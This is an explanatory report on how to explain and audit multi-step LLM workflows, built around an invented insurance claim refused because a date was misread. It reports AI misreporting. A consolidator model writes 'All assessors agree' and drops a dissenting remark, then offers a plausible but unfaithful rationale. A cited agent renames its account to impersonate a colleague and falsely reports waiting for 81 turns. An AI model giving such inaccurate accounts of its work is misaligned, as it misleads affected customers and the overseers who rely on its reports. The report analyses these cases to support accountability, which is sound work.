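# Explaining multi-step AI workflows by keeping intermediate outputs and comparing models

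## What is a multi-step LLM workflow, and what about it needs explaining?

A multi-step LLM workflow is a task that software carries out in several linked steps. One or more large language models (LLMs) do some of the steps, and tools or ordinary code do the rest. Companies use these workflows to answer customers, write and test code, and process insurance claims. Later steps use what earlier steps produced, so the cause of a bad final result can be almost anywhere in the workflow. A customer, an engineer or a regulator may want to know why the software did what it did.

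A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that continues or answers it. Developers train it on very large amounts of data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units, until the outputs improve. The patterns the model uses to handle new text come from this procedure rather than from rules written by a programmer.

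An agent is a language model that chooses its next action from what it has seen so far. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for the model together with its memory and tools. It illustrates the shift to agents with coding assistants. Early ones suggested a fix for a snippet the user pasted in, while newer ones search a whole codebase, plan a change, edit several files and run the result. An agent's action is often a tool call. The model writes a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, the surrounding code executes the function (a database search, say), and the result is added to the model's input as text. Many workflows give the model little choice of action, because a fixed script sets the order of the steps and calls a model only for particular jobs.

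Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before or alongside the answer. Developers train models to do this because it helps the models with hard problems. The text also looks like an explanation, but it may not match the process that produced the answer.

A run is one execution of a workflow, from the request to the final output or action. A trace is the stored step-by-step record of a run. An intermediate output is anything a step produces before the final result, such as a draft, a plan, or a tool result.

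### A refused claim

Insurers already run workflows of this kind. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, a system of seven agents that since July 2025 has handled Australian claims for food spoiled in power cuts. A planner starts the work, and other agents watch data security, check the customer's cover and the weather, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarizes the other agents' decisions for a human, who decides on the payment. Allianz says the steps before the human review take less than five minutes in total. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, and that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025.

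The following workflow is invented, is simpler than Nemo, and has no human at the end. Ruth Hallam's home insurance begins on 1 May 2026. On 4 May a pipe bursts and ruins her kitchen floor. She fills in the insurer's online form, gives the date of the damage as 04/05/2026, and attaches the plumber's invoice. An intake model turns her form into a structured record, and a tool call looks up her policy. Three models from different developers, A, B and C, each receive the same file and write an assessment. A fourth model, the consolidator, reads the three assessments and writes one decision. Ordinary code then pays the claim or sends a refusal. A few minutes later Hallam receives a letter refusing her claim on the grounds that the damage happened before her cover began.

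Hallam would ask which date the insurer used and where it came from. She would also want to know what she could send in to change the decision, and whether any person had looked at it.

The engineer who maintains the workflow would ask which step first went wrong, and whether the fault was in a model, its instructions, the policy lookup or the code between them. The engineer would also ask whether the same claim would fail again if rerun, and how many other claims the fault has affected.

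An auditor is less interested in the kitchen floor claim itself than in which model versions and policy rules were in force that day, whether the record is complete and unaltered, whether people with similar losses were treated similarly, and who had the authority to stop the refusal. Regulators have begun to ask similar questions. In *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, the trade outlet PYMNTS reports that US state regulators are piloting a tool across 12 states to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. In *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants*, PYMNTS expects regulators to want clarity on how an AI system arrived at a routing, a payment recommendation or a fraud flag. When Allianz announced a partnership with the AI developer Anthropic, it described joint work on systems that log every decision, rationale and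 data source.

### Three questions under one "why"

"Why did you refuse my claim?" can be a request for any of three things, and they call for different evidence.

Explaining a workflow can mean describing what happened by listing the steps that ran, with the input and output of each. A good trace contains this list, and reading it doesn't require a theory of language models.

It can mean "which earlier step led to this result?" The answer is a causal claim about the run, and *FALAT* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failed agent runs, defines that claim precisely. The step to look for is the earliest one (or the earliest set) whose correction would change the final output from wrong to expected. The test keeps everything before that step fixed and lets everything after it adjust to the correction. This corrected run never took place, so a trace of the original run doesn't contain it. The test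 also assumes that somebody knows what the right output would have been.

It can also mean asking why a model produced that output from that input, which is a question about the inside of the model. Suppose the trace shows that the intake model recorded Hallam's 04/05 as 5 April, the American reading of the date. Most of the dates in its training data may have been American, the insurer's instructions may have contained an example in that format, or some incidental detail of the form may have led the model to that reading. All of these explanations fit the same input and output.

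The three questions are easy to confuse because the same sentence can be offered as an answer to each. "The claim was refused because the loss came before the cover" accurately reports what the consolidator wrote. But it is wrong as an account of which step caused the refusal, and it contains no information about the model that misread the date.

### Writing a run down

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence

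$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, o_0, \ldots, s_t, a_t, o_t, \ldots, s_T)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action taken in that state (including any tool call), and $o_t$ the observation that comes back. The observation feeds into the next state, $s_{t+1}$, and the cycle repeats until the run ends at $s_T$. They call $s_t$ an internal state, which can mislead. It covers such things as the agent's memory and its current plan, and does not mean the activity inside the neural network. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use nearly the same notation but let the state include the environment too, which matters once an action changes something outside the workflow, such as a bank balance.

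In Hallam's run, $s_0$ is her form with the plumber's invoice attached. Each later state is the same file with the latest results added.

| Step | Action $a_t$ | Observation $o_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Intake model writes the claim record, with 5 April as the date of loss | Format check: valid date |
| 1 | Tool call looks up the policy in force on 5 April | None; cover began on 1 May |
| 2 | Code sends the file to models A, B and C | Three recommendations to refuse; C adds that an invoice of 6 May is oddly late for a leak in April |
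| 3 | Code sends the three assessments to the consolidator | "Refuse: loss precedes cover. All assessors agree." |
| 4 | Code sends the refusal letter | Delivered |

The mistake enters at step 0. The format check passes because 5 April is a valid date, and the lookup is correct for the date it received. All three assessors apply the policy correctly to the record they are given, and they agree because they share that record. C comes close to catching the error, but the consolidator reports the unanimous recommendation and drops C's remark. By step 4, the file contains a wrong refusal with a plausible reason and three supporting opinions.

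In the terms of *FALAT*, the diagnosis replaces $a_0$ with a corrected action $a_0'$ that records 4 May, then reruns the remaining steps. The lookup now finds a policy, the assessors find a covered loss, and the insurer pays if nothing else goes wrong. Correcting step 3 alone might also have saved the claim, if the consolidator had passed C's remark to a person. The diagnosis blames step 0 because the rule is to take the earliest such step. An engineer could still reasonably focus on step 3, because a consolidator that drops one doubt will probably drop others.

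### How early errors reach the end

The example is invented, but failed runs often follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from public collections of multi-agent traces. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, much as happened with C's remark about the invoice. A language model annotated the runs following a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues report no human check of agreement, so the exact counts deserve some caution.

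Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined human-labelled steps from runs in which agents fixed software or worked at a computer terminal. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that increase may come from hard tasks, which would produce clusters of wrong steps even if no error led to another, so the ratio is probably an upper bound on how much one mistake causes another. More important for reviewers, the last step looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed runs. A reviewer who reads only the refusal letter could likewise miss an earlier mistake.

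In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. Even when there is a turning point, careful readers may disagree about where it is. Wang and colleagues marked the earliest deviation that led to the failure, while earlier human annotators of the same runs had marked the step whose correction would have prevented it. The two matched in 40 of 88 runs. In 37, the deviation came earlier, usually because a plan or fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption and the step the annotators had marked acted on it.

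An explanation therefore has to cover the whole run, which is difficult for older explainable AI methods such as SHAP and LIME. These score how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction. When Chaduvula and colleagues applied this kind of scoring to agent runs, it could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but it did not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular one. A run that Wang and colleagues retell shows why. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Explaining any one of those 81 messages from its input would not explain the failure. In a similar medical case in the slides by Zhu, Gandhi and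 colleagues, in *Position*, a palliative-care referral went wrong because of how the system weighted its memory and handed work between components, and no single output would have revealed this.

### Two ways for a model to be opaque

With a complete trace and enough reruns, the engineer can establish that the misread date caused the refusal. Explaining why the intake model misread the date is harder, for two separate reasons.

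Nobody can yet fully explain how a language model produces its output, even with access to all its weights. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and they encode features that the model learned during training and nobody labelled. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computations inside a network, and they have traced some of the circuits behind particular behaviours. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that this work still explains behaviour at a single inference step rather than across a run with many steps.

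The other is that the provider may not give access. Many companies keep their models' weights private and offer only an interface that accepts and returns text. Some also withhold part of the text. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of its o3 and o4-mini models, says that users see only a summary of the reasoning, for safety reasons. Users can read the raw chain of thought from OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

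Suppose that in Hallam's run model A is a hosted model of this kind and model C is an open-weight model on the insurer's own servers. For A, the engineer has the input, the assessment and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. For C, the engineer can also read the raw chain of thought, inspect the weights, and rerun the step on exactly the same model as often as necessary. This helps, but it does not tell the engineer why C raised its doubt about the invoice and recommended refusal anyway. A contract or a law could provide the same access to A, but it would not make either model's weights intelligible, even to A's developer, because that takes research nobody has finished.

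One proposal is to explain a workflow using outputs a reviewer can see instead of the models' internals. The workflow keeps every intermediate output, so that anyone can trace a result back through the earlier steps. It also gives the same input to several different models and keeps their answers side by side, so that the reviewer can see where the models agreed and where they differed. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes a consensus architecture that compares models in this way.

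## What makes an explanation of a workflow usable?

A workflow that keeps every intermediate output, including several models' answers to the same question, gives a reviewer a lot to read. That material still has to be turned into a usable explanation, and researchers, standards bodies and courts have proposed different tests for the result. The refused claim is a convenient case for trying these tests because the insurer has already offered an explanation. It told Ruth Hallam by letter that the damage happened before her cover began.

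### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, developers can train a component to write a reason for each decision, using reasons written by people. The component learns to produce reasons that sound human, but its training doesn't require them to reflect how the model decided. This matters most when someone acts on the reason. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may believe that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case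 in such a situation.

Suppose Hallam complains, and an employee prompts the consolidator to explain the refusal. Its output says that an invoice of 6 May was oddly late for a leak in April, which cast doubt on the claim. The consolidator's decision had left out model C's remark about that date, though the explanation sounds reasonable because the invoice and the remark both exist. The engineer can check whether the remark mattered by deleting it from C's assessment and rerunning the consolidator. The result is still a refusal. If the engineer instead changes the date of loss to 4 May and reruns everything from the policy lookup onwards, the insurer pays.

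The general name for this kind of check is erasure. The reviewer removes the parts of the input that the explanation treats as important and sees whether the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues, whom Jacovi and Goldberg cite, turned the idea into two measures. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its original answer on input $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the input that the explanation picks out. Then

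$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input with $r$ removed. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the answer becomes much less likely without $r$. Its sufficiency score is close to zero, because $r$ alone is almost enough to produce the answer. With a hosted model, the engineer can estimate these probabilities by repeating the call and counting refusals.

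Erasure needs some care in a workflow. An insurer might refuse a claim record without a date because it is incomplete, so replacing the date is a better test than deleting it. Erasure also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The assumption fails in Hallam's run. If the engineer deletes any one of the recommendations from A, B and C, the other two still recommend refusal, and the consolidator refuses. Tested one at a time, none of the three assessments seems to matter, although the consolidator had little else on which to base its decision.

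Careful reading cannot replace such tests. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Readers judge plausibility instead. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation than without it does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. An insurer could accidentally build a similar system if the consolidator wrote fluent reasons for easy claims and clumsy ones for hard claims. Employees who trusted the fluent reasons would make fewer mistakes,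 whether or not those reasons were faithful.

Strict faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for a graded measure, so that a method could count as faithful enough for one model, task or group of similar inputs but not for another. For example, an explanation that points to the date may be reliable for claims near the start of a policy but poor for disputes about what caused a leak.

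Reviewers also need a weaker standard, because they usually cannot see inside the models. An account is trace-faithful if it matches the trace, even if the trace does not show what happened inside the model. The insurer's letter matches what the consolidator wrote. The consolidator's statement "All assessors agree" is only partly trace-faithful, because it matches the three recommendations but omits C's remark.

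### Fitted to the question and the reader

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed what philosophers and psychologists know about everyday explanation. He concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and selective, meaning that they expect one or two of the many contributing causes. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on the same survey to treat explanation as a conversation in which the recipient decides whether the explanation is good enough. The explainer should then follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, which are to be truthful, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear.

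Hallam wants to know why the insurer refused her claim rather than paying it. The explanation is in two dates, 5 April in the claim record and 1 May in her policy. The engineer wants to know why the intake model wrote 5 April rather than 4 May, and would start by checking the model's instructions. An auditor may ask why the claim went straight to a refusal rather than to a claims handler. The reason is a design decision that somebody made before Hallam filled in the form. All three answers come from the same run, but a good answer to one question is mostly irrelevant to the others.

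The letter is a poor explanation by this test. It gives Hallam the insurer's conclusion but not the two dates the insurer used to reach it, so she cannot see that one of them is wrong.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Those reasons should be meaningful to their intended audience, and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. NIST distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. Hallam's refusal was a wrong decision, but an explanation of it could still be accurate, and she needs an accurate explanation to challenge the refusal.

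NIST's fourth principle, knowledge limits, concerns the system more than the explanation. It would have required the workflow to treat "04/05" as ambiguous and ask Hallam which date she meant. It seems reasonable to hold explanations to a similar standard, so an explanation of the refusal should include the fact that nobody knows why the intake model chose the American reading.

### Four criteria and an explanation packet

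Chaduvula and colleagues propose four criteria for explanations of both single predictions and whole runs. Scope is how much the explanation covers, from a single step to the entire run. The letter covers only the consolidator's decision. Grounding is the link to evidence a reviewer can observe, such as the arguments of a tool call or a retrieved document, and the letter contains no such link. Reliability, which they also call faithfulness, is evidence that the explanation reflects what the system did. Auditability is support for debugging and oversight, such as being able to replay one step.

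Chaduvula and colleagues' reliability criterion is less demanding than Jacovi and Goldberg's faithfulness. For agent runs, the evidence they have in mind is replay checks and statistics on how often certain kinds of misbehaviour occur in failed and successful runs. In their experiments, an LLM judge (a language model used to grade another's work) labelled the misbehaviour from the traces alone. Such a judge can help establish that an account is trace-faithful, but it has no more access to the inside of the model than a human reader has. The statistics describe many runs at once and, as Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge, mainly support correlational conclusions. Replay is better evidence about a single run, because the engineer changes something and observes what follows.

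They are also wary of the reasons models give for their own actions, especially when a tool result or a change in memory determined the next step. They suggest setting each stated intention beside the action, tool output and state change that followed it, and showing the reader any mismatch. In Hallam's run, this comparison would put "All assessors agree" next to C's remark about the invoice.

Chaduvula and colleagues combine these ideas in what they call a Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and verification signals, which are the results of checks on whether the explanation is reliable. Their own example is an agent that completes an airline booking. A packet for the refused claim might look like this, with replay results that are as invented as the rest of the case:

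| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The intake model recorded "04/05/2026" as 5 April. Cover began on 1 May, so the lookup found no policy in force and the insurer refused the claim. With 4 May as the date of loss, the insurer would have paid. |
| Evidence and context | Hallam's form and the plumber's invoice; the claim record; the lookup's arguments and result; the three assessments in full; the consolidator's decision; the model versions and instructions in use that day |
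| Verification signals | Intake step on the same form: 5 April in 9 of 10 reruns. Later steps with 4 May substituted: payment in 10 of 10. Recorded date against the day-first format of the form: mismatch. Consolidator's summary against the assessments: C's remark missing. |
| Limits | No evidence on why the intake model read the date as it did. For model A, a reasoning summary at most. |

The last row is an addition to the original packet, which has no place for the questions an explanation leaves unanswered, although a reviewer would want to know them. The number of reruns also matters, because an engineer who reran the intake step only once might have been unlucky, got 4 May, and concluded that the workflow was sound.

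Chaduvula and colleagues used the parts of the packet to organise their own analysis, and they list evaluation with human readers as an open problem. The packet also requires a complete trace, which they concede may not always exist.

### Where the tests conflict

An explanation cannot do equally well on all of these tests. The evidence in the packet is thorough, but Hallam could not be expected to work through it. The explanation in the first row is readable because somebody left out most of the evidence. But omission also caused the fault at step 3, where the consolidator's short, clear summary dropped C's remark. A rule about length would not have prevented this, because the consolidator had to pick out the detail that mattered, and which detail matters is often obvious only after someone has found the fault.

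Greater reliability can also mean explaining less. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) presents a method that represents an opaque agent's behaviour as a graph and lets a person test guesses about the agent's goals. An adjustable setting, called commitment, trades the reliability of the explanations against the overall interpretability of the agent's behaviour. Similarly, an insurer could give reasons only for refusals where a replay had confirmed the cause, or give reasons for every refusal and be wrong more often. Customers who received no reason would probably dislike the first policy.

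Stating the limits of an explanation also makes it less satisfying to read. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), a legal paper, warns that users can feel a false sense of comfort about an agent simply because it has provided an explanation. The "Limits" row works against this, but a company that tests its letters for customer satisfaction will be tempted to drop the row.

The insurer could partly address this by layering the explanation. Hallam would receive three sentences, each linked to the step that supports it, and the engineer or auditor could open the rest of the trace. Someone would still have to choose the three sentences, and the trace doesn't determine which ones to include.

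### What the GDPR requires

European law settles part of the conflict between completeness and readability in the reader's favour. Suppose Hallam lives in Dublin, so EU law applies. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them that are covered by Article 22. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes these as decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The insurer's refusal to pay Hallam very probably qualifies, since no person took part in the decision and it withheld money she was owed under a contract.

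The rule might still apply to a workflow if a person is added at the end. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. That case concerned a score passed between companies, so it is a plausible but uncertain guide to workflows in which an employee routinely approves a model's recommendations.

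C-203/22 is the leading case on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the assessment worked. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used, and how. Providing an algorithm is not enough to meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

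According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, the person must receive an intelligible explanation of the individual case that lets them verify whether the data are accurate. A full description of every step does not meet this requirement, so handing over a complete trace is not enough either. To make the comparison with different data that the Court suggested, the insurer would also have to replay the workflow with the other date.

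A letter written to this standard might tell Hallam that the insurer read her "04/05/2026" as 5 April, that her cover began on 1 May, and that the insurer would have paid for a loss on or after that date. She would immediately see that the insurer had misread the date. The letter would also do well on Miller's tests because it answers her question with the few facts that decided the claim.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement to some degree. The consolidator's story about the late invoice would fail that requirement even if Hallam found it convincing. It is less clear how far the requirement reaches into a language model. The insurer can describe how its workflow used the date, but not the principles by which the intake model read the date, and the case was about a credit score, not a language model. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* also points out that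 researchers have not settled what makes an explanation meaningful for contesting a decision.

An insurer might prefer to keep its instructions to the models secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union does not let a company decide this alone. The company must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

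### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as assessing creditworthiness, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds and uses its own workflow can be both provider and deployer.

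| Article | Duty in the 2024 text | Applies from | Is a complete trace enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Probably, if the system produces one automatically for every run |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months | As for Article 12 | Only if the provider keeps it that long |
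| 26 | The deployer has the same duty to keep logs; it must also monitor the system and, for Annex III uses, tell people that the system makes or assists decisions about them | As for Article 12 | For the logs, if kept; not for the monitoring or the notice |
| 86 | The deployer must give affected people clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 | No, for much the same reason as under the GDPR |

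The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lawmakers used it to postpone the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The date for Annex I systems moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

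Article 86 appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, because it is outside Chapter III and is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. It may have little effect before December 2027, though, because the right depends on a system being high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying systems are among those the Omnibus postponed. For systems already in service before the high-risk rules apply, the amended Article 111 says that the Act applies to operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have separate rules.

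Even then, Hallam could probably not rely on Article 86. The only insurance uses listed in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and the Omnibus did not add home insurance claims. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. If an insurer were covered by the logging duties in Articles 19 or 26, it would have to keep only the logs under its control. If model A's provider returned a summary and kept the raw chain of thought, the insurer would have no duty under those articles to keep the text it never received.

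## What must be recorded so that a run can be reviewed later?

A company can keep its logs for as long as the law requires and still be unable to answer a complaint if the logs lack the one item that would settle it. Ordinary monitoring records how long each call took, what it cost and whether it failed. These records wouldn't help Ruth Hallam, because every step in processing her claim ran quickly and without an error.

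*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader rule: the people who check an agent should be able to observe anything that can influence what the agent does later. Nobody can follow this rule for the inside of a model, but it is workable for what passes between steps, where it leads to a fairly long list of things to record.

### What goes into the record

The record of a model call begins with the full text the model received, as assembled by the surrounding code. The template and the customer's file are not enough, because code often shortens a long file to fit the model's limit, and a reviewer could not tell from them what it cut.

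The record also needs the model's version. Developers often request a model by a general name and let the provider choose the version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. It also includes a field for the server address, because the provider named in a record may not be the one that ran the model.

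Sampling settings matter because a language model does not produce a single answer. It computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one at random with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called temperature. Suppose the choice between 5 April and 4 May comes down to one token, and at $T = 1$ the odds are 9 to 1 for April. At $T = 0.5$ the odds are squared, to 81 to 1, and at $T = 2$ they fall to 3 to 1. An engineer who reruns the step at the wrong temperature will measure the wrong error rate.

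The raw output is the model's text before any code parses, filters or trims it. If the code rejected a malformed answer and called the model again, the record should include the rejected answer too.

The record of a tool call needs both the arguments and the returned result. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because the agent writes the arguments and the environment supplies the result. In Hallam's run, the policy lookup might return "No policy in force on 5 April 2026". A reviewer who saw only this result could think the insurer's database had confirmed the date, when it had only repeated the date in the agent's arguments.

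Some workflows also keep a memory between runs, so the record should show what each step read from it and changed in it. After the refusal, the insurer's workflow might store a note that Hallam claimed for a loss before her cover began, and a fraud check could read that note next year. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of records of agent runs, points out that a false memory can cause an action without providing any support for it. The trace of next year's run would show the note, but a reviewer would need this year's trace to see where it came from.

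An approval entry should record who approved the step, when, and what was on their screen. A step that needed no approval should be marked as such, because a blank could also mean that the approval software failed to write its entry. The remaining fields are timestamps and links that show which output fed which step.

Here is a full record of step 0 in Hallam's run:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
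| Run and step | Run 88213, step 0, workflow version 3.2 |
| Time | 7 May 2026, 09:14:02 to 09:14:05 UTC |
| Input, in full | Instructions, version 14 ("Extract the claim into the fields below. Write dates as YYYY-MM-DD."); Hallam's form, with "04/05/2026" as the date of damage; the plumber's invoice of 6 May |
| Model | Requested: intake-large. Responded: intake-large-2026-03-18. Server address of the provider |
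| Sampling | Temperature 1; no fixed random seed; limit of 800 tokens |
| Raw output, in full | The claim fields, with "2026-04-05" as the date of loss; no rejected attempts |
| Tool call | Format check. Argument: "2026-04-05". Return: "valid date" |
| Memory | Claim record, version 1, created; date of loss changed from empty to 2026-04-05 |
| Approval | None required |
| Links | Used: instructions 14, form, invoice. Produced: claim record 1 |
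| Hashes | Previous entry: 9c41…; this entry: e07b… |

If the insurer had kept the claim record but thrown away the raw output, the engineer could no longer tell whether the model wrote 5 April or copied "04/05/2026" correctly before a date parser with American settings converted it to 5 April. A fault in the model requires new instructions or a different model, while a fault in the parser might take one line of code to fix.

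If the record doesn't show which version of the model responded, the insurer cannot work out which other customers to contact. The provider may have started using the name "intake-large" for a new version in March. Claims from February and April would then have gone through different versions but been recorded under the same name.

The links become important once anything has two versions. If an employee corrects the date in the claim record while the assessors are still working, nobody can tell without links which version model A assessed. Timestamps aren't enough, because A may have received its copy before the correction and answered afterwards.

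### From links to a graph

Together, the links form a provenance graph, which shows where each piece of data came from. The usual standard for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which has three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process that uses or generates entities, and an agent is a person or any kind of software responsible for an activity. The term "agent" therefore covers much more in PROV than language models that choose their next action.

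In PROV's terms, the step that sent Hallam's letter used a decision, which the consolidator's activity generated. That activity used three assessments, and the activities that generated those assessments all used claim record 1. The intake activity generated the claim record from her form. A reviewer can trace these links backwards from the letter to the form, or forwards from the claim record to everything the wrong date could have affected.

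*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to language models. It adds classes for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses, and stores the model's name, provider and temperature with each call. Programmers add a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around each model, and the software captures the records as the workflow runs. The resulting graph is meant to show which data led an agent to a decision, how that decision changed the workflow, which later outputs it affected, and where wrong data entered and spread.

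Souza and colleagues tried this on a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent calls GPT-4o to choose the settings for each layer. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so one bad choice could affect many later ones. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. It showed that the graph could answer such queries, but not that engineers find faults faster with it.

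The links in a graph rest on different kinds of evidence, even though they may look equally solid. The survey by Wang and colleagues defines nine kinds of link and records how each link came to exist. The software running the workflow can log directly that the consolidator received C's assessment, but someone reading the log can only infer that the refusal depended on it. "All assessors agree" is the consolidator's own claim about its inputs, and the survey treats such claims as the weakest kind of evidence.

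### Who contributed to the harm

The difference between receiving something and depending on it becomes important when several companies might be to blame. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that provenance has to meet three conditions before anyone can assign responsibility. It must measure how much each party contributed, tie that measurement to records of what ran, and be available early enough for someone to intervene. They define the causal contribution of a party $p$ to a harm $\omega$ in a run $\tau$ as

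$$\kappa_p = P(\omega \mid \tau) - P(\omega \mid \tau')$$

The first term is the probability of the harm in the actual run. The second is its probability in $\tau'$, a version of the run that removes $p$'s relevant decisions or replaces them with neutral ones, and keeps everything else the same as far as that makes sense. If the later steps always refuse the claim when they receive 5 April and never when they receive 4 May, then $\kappa$ is 1 for whoever is responsible for the intake step. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility only for harms a party could reasonably have foreseen, and an insurer whose form puts the day first could have foreseen this one.

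Hu and colleagues call $\kappa$ a theoretical anchor because nobody observes it directly, and suggest approximating it with traces, replay and controlled changes. The definition can also miss shared causes, as erasure did when the engineer deleted one assessment at a time. If models A, B and C had each misread the policy, $\kappa$ could be zero for all three providers. Under Hu and colleagues' rules, none of the three would then bear individual responsibility, and the remaining responsibility would fall to institutions such as regulators or certifiers.

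Their experiments tested the more modest claim that a monitor can predict from the first part of a run whether it will fail. The monitors they trained did much better than random scoring on four benchmarks. In web-browsing tasks, for example, a return to the homepage about a quarter of the way through the run carried an estimated failure risk of 0.857. Hu and colleagues describe this as a causal signal, but a monitor could predict failure equally well from a symptom rather than a cause. Although the results are good evidence that failure is predictable from an unfinished trace, they don't show who was responsible.

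### The state of a common format

Reviewers also have trouble combining records if every vendor uses its own field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes shared names for monitoring data, including a set for generative AI. It represents a run as a tree of spans, each a single timed operation such as a model call. The span for a model call is named after the operation and the requested model, so assessor A's call might appear as "chat model-a".

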